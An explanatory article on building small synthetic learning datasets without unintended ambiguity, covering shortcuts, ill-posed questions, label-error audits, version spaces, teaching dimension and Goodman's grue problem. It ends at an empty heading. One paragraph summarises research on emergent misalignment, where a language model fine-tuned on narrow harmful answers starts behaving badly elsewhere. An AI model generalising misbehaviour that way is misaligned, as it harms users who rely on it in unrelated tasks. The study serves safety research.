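# Designing small toy learning datasets free of unintended ambiguity

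## What toy datasets are and what they are built to test

A toy dataset is a small set of examples, usually generated by a computer program, that researchers use to test whether a learning system can acquire one particular skill, such as telling circles from squares or working out which of several overlapping rectangles is on top. The test is valid only if a learner needs that skill to get the answers right. Many toy datasets can be solved without it, and the reason is often hard to see from the examples.

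### Learning from examples

A learning dataset consists of inputs and labels, where each label is the answer that goes with an input. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each input is a small image and each label is the digit that someone wrote. The learner is a program with many adjustable values, in most current work a neural network. It computes an answer for an input, compares the answer with the label, and shifts its values slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes over the examples, its answers match or nearly match the labels. The learner then has a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that were not used in training.

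A learner could match every training label by storing the examples, so researchers train it on one set of examples and count its correct answers on a separate test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick on which the whole field depends. On MNIST, the best methods now label about 99.87% of the test images correctly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers regard the dataset as solved.

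### Why researchers generate their own data

Nobody decided what went into the mass of available photographs and web text, which is a drawback when using them to find out what a learner can do, even though a learner that works in the world will have to cope with them. In *Investigating Neural Architectures by Synthetic Dataset Design*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) gave a picture of overlapping plain rectangles to two leading depth-estimation networks trained on natural images. A person sees at once which rectangle is in front, but the networks did badly. Their output got brighter towards the bottom of the picture, although nothing in the picture called for it, probably because the nearest ground in photographs usually lies along the lower edge. A good score on photographs therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from geometry and how much from position.

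Courtois and colleagues then wrote a generator, the program that produces the inputs and labels of a toy dataset, for pictures containing only rectangles. The depth order follows from colour, the junctions where edges meet and the convexity of the shapes. Rectangles can be any size, so a network has to connect clues that lie far apart. A U-Net, a common type of network for image tasks, had trouble doing this. Because the pictures contain no noise or other clues, they could attribute the failure to the network's structure. All their experiments together take less than a day on one graphics processor.

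*Synbols* (Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) introduces a generator that gives researchers fine control over low-resolution images of letters and other symbols. The researcher sets a probability distribution for each attribute, including character, font, position, scale and rotation, and can change one attribute and draw 10,000 new images with two lines of code. Most of the networks tested in the paper trained on 100,000 images in about three minutes, whereas top results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, could at that time take two weeks on a single processor.

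A generator also supplies a rule that is correct by definition. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) evaluates a method for explaining image classifiers on artificial images with 16 visual concepts. The rules that determine an image's class use twelve of these concepts. The other four appear in the images but don't affect the class, so an explanation that cites one of them is known to be wrong without human annotation. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses points in a plane labeled by a geometric rule, so anyone can plot a model's answers across the whole plane and compare them with the true boundary.

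Language models pose a further difficulty because they are trained on vast crawls of the web, and, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out, their evaluators neither know nor control what that data contains. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) adds that natural text is "skills-mixed", so a model can get better at predicting it by memorising facts while its reasoning stays poor. Allen-Zhu therefore designed five synthetic tasks, each testing one skill, and compares them to the frictionless planes of physics. In one task, Depo, the input lists which name follows which, and the model must output the name *k* steps after a given one without writing out intermediate steps.

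In Part 4.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 language models on web text to test whether results from toy tasks carry over. The largest models had 8 billion adjustable values and cost roughly $100,000 each to train, 100 to 1,000 times as much as a run on the toy tasks. The improvements that the toy tasks had predicted for several network designs largely appeared. The toy tasks had also pointed to a weakness that ordinary benchmarks did not reveal. One model with a fixed-size memory scored 67.9 on a standard average of 13 benchmarks, against 67.1 for a Transformer, the usual design for language models. Allen-Zhu then gave both models a few birth years scattered through 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated text and asked for one of them. The Transformer answered correctly 98.2% of the time and the fixed-memory model 68.2%.

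For multi-step reasoning, the toy tasks clearly separated the model designs, but in the large runs nearly every model scored close to chance even on two-step questions, so the comparison was inconclusive. The evidence that toy results transfer is good for some skills and missing for others, and it comes from the person who designed the toy tasks.

AI safety researchers use small datasets for similar reasons. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly elsewhere too. They asked whether the bad behaviour spreads according to a prompt's topic or its kind of task. Nobody can set the similarity of two topics to a chosen value in natural language, so they built an artificial dataset alongside a natural-language one.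 Each artificial prompt is a random walk through hidden "steps", and the task determines which step is the answer. For one task, the "aligned" answer is the last step and the "misaligned" answer is the first. In both datasets, the behaviour spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. Askin and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial dataset contains nothing harmful, so it can only show how a change in behaviour spreads.

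Some researchers value toy datasets most for their speed. *Omniscaling to MNIST* trains 256 small digit classifiers in 15 seconds and recommends trying new methods at that scale first, but warns that success there is not sufficient. A reader objected that MNIST is too easy, because a very simple learner solves it and a good idea may look worthless when there is nothing left to improve.

### A world of eight objects

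A world with only eight possible objects is enough to show how toy datasets go wrong. Each object has a shape (circle or square), a colour (red or blue) and a size (small or large). The label is "yes" for every circle and "no" for every square. "Circle" is the intended rule, the one the designer wants the learner to acquire.

Psychologists have long used objects much like these to study how people learn categories. In *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments*, students in Croatia sorted triangles and squares that were small or large and black or white. The design goes back to Roger Shepard and colleagues. Houser (2024) explains in *A boundedly rational model for category learning* that there are 70 ways to divide eight such objects into two groups of four, but only six differ in structure; the rest come from swapping one property for another. People do best when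 a single property decides the group, and worst when they have to memorise all eight objects. *Comparing methods of category learning* describes these categories as among the simplest that are not trivial. A rule such as "circle" depends only on shape, so if a learner fails to learn it, the examples are a more likely cause than the difficulty of the rule.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a property of an input that predicts its label better than chance. In the eight-object world, shape is a perfect cue. If the generator produces all eight objects equally often, colour is not a cue, because half of the red objects and half of the blue objects are circles. But if a flaw in the generator makes every circle red and every square blue, colour becomes a second perfect cue.

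Researchers sometimes plant such a cue on purpose. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) uses images whose layout, shape and outline define 18 classes. It adds a version in which colour also correlates with class, to test whether a network still learns the defining properties.

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the generated data by using cues other than the one the designer intended. "Red" is a shortcut under the flawed generator. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the designer's purpose, since someone who wanted a colour detector would call "circle" the shortcut. Animals find shortcuts too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) repeat a story they heard from a colleague about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour but were actually smelling the paint.

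Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy dataset with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on them did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places. At least three features separate the stars from the moons in the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in those pictures showed which feature the designers intended the network to use. A convolutional network could not have used position, because it applies the same detectors at every point of an image.

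Geirhos and colleagues use this to classify possible rules into nested groups. Most rules do not fit the training set. Some fit it but fail on new examples from the same source, which is known as overfitting. Others also pass that test but fail when conditions change, and these are called shortcuts. The intended rule still works when conditions change.

All four kinds exist in the eight-object world. Suppose the flawed generator produces its four objects (small and large red circles, small and large blue squares) equally often, and the training set is so small that it happens to leave out the small blue square.

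| Objects that get "yes" | Correct on the 3 training objects | Correct on the generator's 4 objects | Correct on all 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ones | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All except large blue ones | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Red ones | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Circles | 3 | 4 | 8 |

A test set from the same generator exposes the odd rule about large blue objects as soon as it includes a small blue square. It cannot expose the rule "red", because that would require a blue circle or a red square, and the generator never makes either.

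### Why a larger test set does not help

The point holds for any generator. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the generator produces input *x*, then a rule's expected accuracy is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all inputs it labels correctly. Two rules that agree on every input with *p*(*x*) > 0 have the same accuracy on a generated test of any size. If two rules disagree on some inputs, their expected accuracies differ by at most the total probability of those inputs.

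That limit still applies when the generator is slightly less flawed. Suppose one object in a thousand has the "wrong" colour. The rule "red" then scores 99.9%, and a test set of 1,000 objects has about a 37% chance of containing no object that would expose the rule. If one object in ten has the wrong colour, "red" scores 90%, which reveals that the learner makes errors but not why. A learner that goes by shape and misjudges every tenth object would get the same score.

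A test set with different proportions does separate them. When all eight objects appear in equal numbers, the accuracy of "red" falls to 50%, the same as guessing. Lacoste and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind with their symbol generator. A 12-layer network recognised 95% of characters when the test images came from the same mix as the training images, and 82% when the test images had rotations that were absent from training. For one simpler network, the figure fell from 69% to 6%. They also trained the 12-layer network to identify fonts, and its accuracy dropped from 39% to 26% on characters that were absent from training. They suspect that much of the 39% came from memorising pairs of character and font.

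### Three ways to go wrong

Shortcuts are one of three faults that can spoil a toy dataset. The most basic is an input without a single right answer. If the generator crops a picture so that only a patch of red remains, no rule can recover the shape. If a picture contains a red circle and a blue circle and the question is "What colour is the circle?", there are two right answers, but the dataset accepts only one.

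Even when every input has exactly one right answer, the training examples may fit several rules. If a small red circle is labeled "yes" and a large blue square "no", the rule could be "circle", "red", "small", or many stranger ones. Alignment researchers have called this *inductive ambiguity*. For example, the same set of photographs might separate tanks from no tanks, or cloudy days from sunny ones. The generator may be sound in such cases, and more examples from it, or better chosen ones, would show which rule is correct.

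The remaining fault is an irrelevant property that predicts the label throughout the data, and adding more examples does not fix it. The property can be much harder to notice than colour. Even in logic puzzles with provably correct answers, surface statistics of the text can reveal the answer. This fault overlaps with the previous one when the property predicts the label perfectly. If every circle is red and every square is blue, colour predicts the label and the examples fit two rules. If one object in ten has the wrong colour, a large training set will contain all eight objects, so only the rule "circle" will fit every example, but a learner can still get nine answers out of ten right by using colour alone.

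## Inputs with exactly one right answer

An item is well-posed if its input contains enough information to determine exactly one right answer. Most generators start from a hidden description of a situation, such as a list of objects with their shapes and positions. They turn this description into an input, for example a picture, and compute the label from the same description. The learner sees only the input, so the item is well-posed only if every situation that could have produced that input has the same single answer.

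Items fail in three ways, and each needs a different repair. Some labels contradict the input, or the same input appears twice with different labels, and the designer must correct the generator. Some inputs have several valid answers, such as a picture of a red circle and a blue circle with the question "What colour is the circle?" The designer can drop such an item, accept both answers, or add a convention such as "name the leftmost circle". Other inputs contain too little information, as when the generator crops a picture to a patch of red and the shape is no longer visible. Comparing the label with the generator's records won't reveal this fault, because the records contain the true shape.

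Missing information limits the score that any learner can reach. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the generator produces input *x* with label *y*, the best possible expected accuracy is the sum, over all inputs, of the largest *p*(*x*, *y*) for that input. In the eight-object world, half of all red patches come from circles. If the generator crops one picture in ten, a perfect learner scores 95% on average, and an observer might blame the learner for the other 5%. Consistently wrong labels do not lower the limit, but a learner has to copy the mistake to reach it.

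### Three requirements and three datasets

Courtois and colleagues, who built the rectangle pictures, set three requirements for a dataset that tests one property of a network. First, the labels must be unambiguous, with no contradictions and no input that has several valid labels. Second, an algorithm must exist that recovers the exact answer from the input alone, so that 100% accuracy is possible in principle. Third, only a network with the property under test must be able to work out the answer. To ensure this, the designer has to know every cue in the data, so Courtois and colleagues insist on simplicity.

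Their rectangle pictures measure 128 by 128 pixels, and most contain ten rectangles. The answer is a second picture, in which a pixel is brighter the more rectangles lie beneath it. The three cues to depth (colour, junctions and convexity) work as follows:

- Each rectangle has a single colour, so a network can tell that two separated pieces belong together.
- Where one rectangle partly covers another, the edge of the lower one stops at the edge of the upper one and forms a T.
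- Rectangles have no notches, so a shape with a piece missing must continue underneath its neighbour.

All of these concern the relative depth of the rectangles. In a photograph, a network can recognise a patch of sky and infer that it is distant, but it cannot infer the depth of a small patch in a rectangle picture from that patch alone.

Even this simple world produces pictures whose depth order can't be determined. Suppose a red and a blue rectangle overlap, and a green one hides the entire overlap. The pixels are the same whether red or blue is higher, so no algorithm can recover the order. Courtois and colleagues filtered out most pictures with hidden T-junctions or aligned edges, and trained the same network on filtered and unfiltered data. On filtered test pictures, the network trained on unfiltered data got the depth order wrong for 6.0% of sampled pixel pairs, compared with 1.8%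 for the network trained on filtered data. Some of this gain may have come from the closer match between training and test pictures.

In the second, simpler dataset, each input is a 64 × 64 black image with one white pixel, and the answer is a 21 × 21 white square centred on that pixel. The pixel's position is the only cue. The dataset tests translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The white pixel is near the middle in the 484 training images and further out in the 1,452 test images. Together, the images cover all 44 × 44 positions where the square fits.

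Courtois and colleagues compared several ways of giving a network information about position. They scored each by the area that the predicted and true squares share, divided by the total area they cover. One version scored 98.7% on the training images but 24.7% on the test images, so it had learned answers specific to the positions it had seen. Another scored 100% on both. The first network learned the wrong rule even though every training image has exactly one right answer.

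A third dataset may contain some unanswerable items. Each input has 128 places, and each place has one of ten colours. Every colour has a code, but half of the places hide theirs, and the network has to fill in the missing codes by finding the same colour elsewhere. The best network reached 99.87% accuracy. Courtois and colleagues suspect that some colours were too similar to tell apart, but it is also possible that some hidden codes were not shown anywhere in the input. If the generator picks colours and hidden places independently at random, each of the other 127 places has a 5% chance of showing the code that a hidden place needs. The chance that none of them does is 0.95<sup>127</sup>, or about 0.15%, which is close to the 0.13% error rate. A generator can rule this out by checking that every colour in an input shows its code at least once.

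### Ill-posed and degenerate questions

In a dataset of pictures and questions, a question can lack a single right answer even if the picture is clear. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) has 100,000 computer-drawn pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with almost a million generated questions. Each question comes with a small program. For "What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?", the program finds the sphere, collects everything to its right, keeps the cubes and reads off the colour. Wherever the wording implies a single object, the program checks that exactly one is left, and otherwise flags the question as *ill-posed*.

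Johnson and colleagues also exclude *degenerate* questions, which contain a description that nobody needs in order to find the answer. Small changes to one picture are enough to produce both faults:

| Objects from left to right | Cubes right of the sphere | "What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube, sphere, red cube | 1 | Red; the sphere is needed |
| Blue cube, sphere, red cube, green cube | 2 | Ill-posed: red or green |
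| Blue cube, sphere | 0 | Ill-posed: no such cube |
| Sphere, red cube | 1 | Degenerate: red, but there is only one cube |
| Red cube, sphere, red cube | 1 | Red; the sphere is needed to pick out the cube but not its colour |

The degenerate question has exactly one right answer, and a learner that ignores the sphere will find it. A designer who checks only that each question has one right answer would keep this one, although it does not test spatial reasoning.

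The last row is harder to fix. The question passes both of CLEVR's checks, since there are two cubes and only the sphere shows which one is meant. But both cubes are red, so a learner can pick either and still answer correctly. To measure how common such cases are, Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each question's program to find the shortest version that still gave the same answer for that picture. Networks made more errors on questions whose shortest version was longer. The length of the original question made no clear difference, which suggests that the networks often did not need all of its steps.

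A learner can also sometimes use position as a shortcut, finding "the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the picture. When Johnson and colleagues left out the questions that can be answered this way, their strongest network did significantly worse at naming the properties of objects. A partial-input test that withholds the picture would miss both shortcuts, because both use the picture.

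### How often real datasets fail

Generators can produce labeling errors in bulk, even though they are meant to prevent them. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) audited two public collections of programs that generate puzzles for language models. Language models reviewed the code and sample puzzles, then people judged the suspicious cases and reproduced each confirmed fault. The audit found serious defects in 13 of 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators in SynLogic.

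One SynLogic program generates futoshiki, a number puzzle with "less than" and "greater than" signs between cells. It fills in the grid and then draws each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. Each sign has an even chance of being wrong, so with the usual four signs, one stored solution in 16 is expected to satisfy them all. Another program replaces some objects in a story, mentions only the new objects' size and material, and then uses their colour or smell as the answer to a question. A Reasoning Gym task stores the number of rectangles the program drew, but overlapping borders can form more.

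Another ten generators in SynLogic and six in Reasoning Gym store one solution without establishing that it is the only one. Sileo and colleagues do not count these as defects, because a better scorer could accept every valid solution, but the scorers in Reasoning Gym reject the alternatives. The generator in *ClassicLogic* (2026) avoids the problem by removing a clue only if a complete solver still finds exactly one solution. Sileo and colleagues point out that their audit was neither independent nor blinded, since they were comparing SynLogic and Reasoning Gym with their own collection. They also counted faulty programs, so their figures do not give the share of faulty puzzles.

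Other audits count individual items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave the questions from 15 benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the stored one. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they judged 26 to be badly written and one to have the wrong label. For SVAMP, a similar set, the figures were 27 and three. One GSM8K problem is about how many fish two people caught. The stored answer, 32, includes starfish, and without them it would be 17. Among three program-generated logic tasks, two had no faulty questions in samples of 200 and the third had nine. These counts are minimums, because the method misses a faulty question if every model gives the stored answer.

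Such faults can account for most of the errors recorded on a benchmark. On SVAMP, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the bad questions.

Logic datasets that people or language models annotate can be much worse. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports a manual check of two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. In FOLIO, 117 of 275 formulas were wrong, and in 37 of those cases the English was also ambiguous. In MALLS, which GPT-4 generated, 42 of 100 formulas were wrong. The same procedure found no errors in 213 control items, so it does not flag everything. A wrong formula can still give the right yes-or-no answer, so these rates do not apply to tasks that use only the final answers.

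In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used 114 models' answers to about 21,000 items to find those on which stronger models agreed with the stored answer less often than weaker models did. A language model that weighed the opinions of several others judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. That figure applies only to these flagged items, not to the benchmarks as a whole. Some errors came from mechanical labeling rules and some from older datasets that nobody had corrected. Other items had no single best answer, for example because two of the options were the same.

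A designer who keeps only the items that models fail on will collect mislabeled items along with hard ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges examined the non-ImageNet part of a "hard" image benchmark, and both marked 35.6% of the labels as wrong.

Wrong labels can also raise a score. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) describes a system that turns short stories into logical facts and derives the answer from them. On 1,000 items from StepGame, a generated dataset about relative positions, its answer differed from the label 108 times, and the label was wrong in 107 of those cases. A network trained on StepGame scored higher than the logical system on the shortest problems. According to the paper, the network had learned to repeat the dataset's mistakes.

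### The objection that real tasks are vague

People often have to act on unclear instructions and poor pictures, so a dataset without any ambiguity may test something artificial. The survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) makes this criticism of CLEVR, whose pictures don't always reflect the lighting, variety and ambiguity of real images. Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) found that methods tended to score either almost perfectly or close to chance on bAbI, a set of generated question-answering tasks, and that these scores did not track scores on human-written benchmarks.

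Johnson and colleagues write that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself" and recommend using it with other datasets. Courtois and colleagues acknowledge that a network design that succeeds on their tasks may not transfer to natural images.

Artificial tasks can still teach useful skills. When Sileo and colleagues added their puzzles to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, its score on DROP, a reading test with human-written questions, rose from 33.1 to 41.7. Gains on two other reasoning tests were one point or less. The experiment is evidence that skills transfer from generated puzzles, but not that clean labels caused the gain, because Reasoning Gym also raised the DROP score, to 39.2, despite its faulty generators.

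Vague items in a toy dataset don't reward a learner for noticing ambiguity. If a picture shows two circles of different colours and the dataset accepts only one colour as the answer, a learner that points out the problem gets no credit, while one that guesses is right half the time. To test whether a learner recognises an unanswerable question, a designer can make "no solution" the right answer. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) does this for mazes by placing an obstacle at a junction that every path uses, then running an exhaustive search to confirm that there is no way through. Unanswerable questions written without such a check are often flawed. In SQuAD2.0, a reading test that deliberately includes unanswerable questions, Vendrow and colleagues found many that were ambiguous or made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

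## Several rules that fit the same examples

Every item in a dataset can be well-posed while the dataset as a whole still fits more than one rule. For example, a small red circle labeled "yes" and a large blue square labeled "no" fit the rule "red" as well as the rule "circle".

A dataset has rule ambiguity when two or more rules fit all its training examples but disagree on other inputs. This definition depends on a rule class, the set of rules that the designer assumes the learner will choose from. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a method that keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and removes those that conflict with each new example. Mitchell discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectra.

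For a rule class *H* and examples (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>), ..., (*x*<sub>n</sub>, *y*<sub>n</sub>), the version space is the set of rules *r* in *H* with *r*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = *y*<sub>i</sub> for all *i*. If it contains more than one rule, the examples are ambiguous. If it is empty, either a label is wrong or the intended rule is not in *H*.

### Counting the surviving rules

The eight-object world is small enough to count survivors by hand, and the count depends heavily on the rule class. Three classes are enough to show this:

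- **Single-attribute rules.** There are six: circle, square, red, blue, small and large.
- **"Or" rules.** Each has a list of properties and gives "yes" for any object with at least one of them, as in "circle or red". For each attribute, the list can include one value, the other value or neither, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. They include the six single-attribute rules and the empty list, which gives "no" for everything.
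- **All rules.** Each of the eight objects can be a "yes" or a "no", so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256.

The intended rule is "circle", and the examples arrive one at a time.

| Example added | Single-attribute rules left | "Or" rules left | All rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 27 | 256 |
| Small red circle: yes | 3 | 19 | 128 |
| Large blue square: no | 3 | 7 | 64 |
| Large blue circle: yes | 1 | 4 | 32 |
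| Small red square: no | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The large blue square removes no single-attribute rules, because the three left after the small red circle ("circle", "red" and "small") all give "no" for it. The square does remove 12 "or" rules, such as "circle or blue".

After the large blue circle is added, "circle" is the only single-attribute rule that fits the dataset, but three "or" rules also fit: "circle or red", "circle or small" and "circle or red or small". A designer who considered only single attributes would miss these and call the dataset unambiguous. All three give "yes" for a small red square, so labeling that object "no" eliminates them.

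Sixteen of the 256 rules still fit, because four objects have not appeared and each could be labeled "yes" or "no". One of the sixteen gives "yes" only for small red circles and large blue circles. Taking a vote among the sixteen wouldn't help either, because eight give "yes" for the large red circle and eight give "no", and the split is the same for the other three missing objects.

### Why omitted inputs leave their labels open

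The same thing happens in any dataset that omits some of the possible inputs. The argument is short:

1. Training examples restrict a rule only at the inputs they contain.
2. Take the intended rule and change its label at one omitted input. The altered rule still fits every example.
3. The altered rule and the intended rule disagree at that input.
4. If the rule class contains both, the dataset therefore has rule ambiguity.

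With two labels and *m* omitted inputs, there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> ways to fill in the missing labels, and the examples fit all of them. So a dataset with gaps can be unambiguous only relative to a rule class that excludes the altered rules. Since the altered rules fit the examples as well as the intended one does, excluding them has to be justified by something else, usually knowledge of the learner. In the stars and moons dataset of Geirhos and colleagues, a designer can exclude rules based on position if the network is convolutional.

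Step 2 requires an omitted input, so the argument doesn't apply to a dataset that lists every input. If all eight objects appear with their labels, only one of the 256 rules fits. But then no new objects remain for a test, and a learner that stores a table of eight answers does as well as one that detects circles. The two learners have the same rule, since a rule here is only an assignment of labels to inputs. No set of labels can show which of two methods a learner uses if the methods agree on every input.

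A dataset can also rarely include every possible example. If each pixel in a 64 × 64 picture can be black or white, the number of possible pictures has 1,234 digits. Courtois and colleagues could have trained on every position of their white pixel, but then they would have had nothing new to test on.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in which a second rule that fits the same observations is easy to overlook. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*.

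The grue problem can be written as a learning dataset in which each input is an emerald with the date of its first examination, and the label is its colour. All the training dates are earlier than *t*. One rule gives "green" for every date, and the other, the grue rule, switches from "green" to "blue" at *t*. A million more emeralds from before *t* would not separate them. If the rule class contains only "always green" and "always blue", a single emerald is enough to identify the rule. Most people are sure that the grue rule is wrong, for reasons that are not in the dataset.

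### How many examples a rule needs

Once the designer has fixed a rule class, the number of examples needed to single out a rule has an exact answer. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagine a helpful teacher who knows the intended rule and picks the examples. A teaching sequence is a list of labeled examples that only the intended rule fits. The teaching dimension of a rule class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule in the class needs the most examples. For a rule class *C*, with |*T*| for the length of a sequence *T*, they write it as

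TD(*C*) = max<sub>*c* in *C*</sub> min<sub>*T* teaches *c*</sub> |*T*|

Goldman and Kearns require the teaching sequence to work for every learner whose rule fits the examples. Otherwise the teacher and learner could agree on a code, such as showing a certain object first to mean "the rule is circle", and the examples would no longer have to exclude other rules. The requirement suits toy datasets because the designer often doesn't know which fitting rule a network will learn.

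Identifying "circle" among the six single-attribute rules takes two examples. A small red circle and a large blue circle, both labeled "yes", have only their shape in common. One example is never enough, because any single labeled object fits three of the six rules. The other five rules also take two examples each, so the teaching dimension of this class is two.

Two examples can also be badly chosen, as the small red circle and large blue square showed. The eight objects form 28 pairs. If the intended rule is "circle", only eight of these pairs rule out every alternative. Another 16 leave two possible rules, and the four pairs of complete opposites leave three. A designer who draws two different objects at random therefore has a 29% chance of an unambiguous dataset.

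Larger classes of rules need more examples. For rules like the "or" rules, Goldman and Kearns's formula gives the smaller of *r* + 2 and *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of two-valued attributes and *r* is the number that appear in the rule. "Circle" therefore needs three examples: two squares that are opposite in colour and size, both labeled "no", and one circle labeled "yes". The two squares rule out every property on the list except "circle", and the circle rules out the empty list. The hardest "or" rules need four examples. Among all 256 rules, every rule needs all eight examples, because leaving any one out leaves two rules that fit the rest.

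The difference grows quickly as the objects get more attributes. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 possible objects. Two examples are still enough to distinguish "circle" from the other single-attribute rules, and three are enough to distinguish it from the "or" rules, but distinguishing it from all other rules takes all 1,024.

The number of rules in a class is a poor guide to how many examples it needs. Goldman and Kearns describe a class that, for eight objects, has nine rules. The first rule gives "yes" for every object, and each of the others gives "yes" for all but one. To teach the first rule, the teacher must show all eight objects, because any missing object could be the exception. To teach any of the other rules, the teacher only has to show the exception. Removing the first rule lowers the teaching dimension from eight to one.

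Rectangles on a grid, with sides along the grid lines, are at the other extreme. A 20 × 20 grid has 44,100 of them, yet at most six labeled points are enough to identify any one. The teacher labels two opposite corners of the rectangle "yes" and the two neighbouring points just outside each of those corners "no". Six points are enough largely because the region is assumed to be a single rectangle. If it could also be a rectangle plus a stray point somewhere else, these examples would no longer be enough.

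Finding the shortest teaching sequence can be hard. Each example excludes some rival rules, and the sequence has to exclude them all with as few examples as possible. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to the set cover problem, which has no known fast method that always finds the best answer. Repeatedly picking the example that excludes the most remaining rivals gives a sequence whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. Designers who can't list every rival need another way to secure a unique rule.

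### Whether simplicity settles the question

Most of the rivals in these counts are strange, and a sensible learner might never adopt them. After the four examples in the table, "circle" needs one property and the other fifteen survivors need at least two, so a learner that prefers the simplest fitting rule would choose "circle" without seeing the remaining objects. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* distinguishes two ways of favouring some rules over others. A learner can be restricted to one kind of rule, such as conjunctions ("red and circle"), or it can represent every rule but prefer some of them, as decision-tree learners do when they favour smaller trees. A decision tree labels an object by checking its properties one after another, and the tree for "circle" needs only one check.

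A preference for simple rules resolves much of the ambiguity. It is also less brittle than a restriction, because more examples can still lead the learner to a complicated rule when the simple ones fail. But it gives no reason to choose between "circle", "red" and "small" when all three fit, and the simplest rule may not be the intended one. Suppose the intended rule is about shape, but every circle in a set of pictures is bright and every square is dark. Average brightness is easier to compute than shape, so the preference makes the learner more likely to pick the wrong rule.

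Simplicity also depends on the language the rules are written in. Suppose a language has words for colour and size but none for shape. Instead, it has "zib", which means a red circle or a blue square, and "zab", which means a blue circle or a red square. It can still describe all eight objects. The training set consists of the four red objects, with the two circles labelled "yes" and the two squares labelled "no".

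| Object | "Circle" | "Zib" |
|---|---|---|
| Red circles (training) | yes | yes |
| Red squares (training) | no | no |
| Blue circles | yes | no |
| Blue squares | no | yes |

An English speaker finds that "circle" is the only single-attribute rule that fits, while a speaker of the other language finds that the only one is "zib". Both would call the dataset unambiguous, but they would disagree about every blue object.

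"Zib" may seem an artificial mixture of shape and colour to the English speaker, but "circle" is just as much of a mixture to the other speaker, who would define it as a red zib or a blue zab. Goodman's example has the same symmetry. Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding words whose definitions refer to a particular time, which would rule out "grue". Goodman's answer, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. In a language that starts from "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to refer to *t*.

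Simplicity has a partial defence. If it means the length of the shortest program for a rule, then switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. That amount hardly matters when rules are long and data plentiful. But the rules in toy datasets are usually short, and "circle" and "zib" are only one definition apart, so a small constant is enough to reverse their order.

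Goodman's solution relied on the history of a language. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses have the same record, Goodman chose the one with the better entrenched words. This is a plausible description of how people choose, but a small network trained from scratch on pictures has no such history. Which rule it learns depends on its structure and its training method.

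Rules can be ranked without using a language. Goldman and Kearns discuss a measure due to Natarajan, for which the learner must choose the most specific rule that fits, meaning one whose "yes" objects are also "yes" objects under every other rule that fits. That ranking is the same for English speakers and users of "zib". Among all 256 rules, however, the most specific one that fits gives "yes" only for the training circles, so the learner would reject every new circle. For this preference to select "circle", the designer also has to restrict the rule class.

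An appeal to simplicity is therefore a claim about a particular learner. Designers test such claims by training networks on deliberately ambiguous data and seeing which rule the networks adopt. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists several models of teaching that came after Goldman and Kearns, including preference-based ones. In these, the teacher knows how the learner ranks rules and can leave out examples that the ranking makes unnecessary. A designer who is wrong about the ranking will leave out examples that the learner needs.

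### Asking which rule was meant

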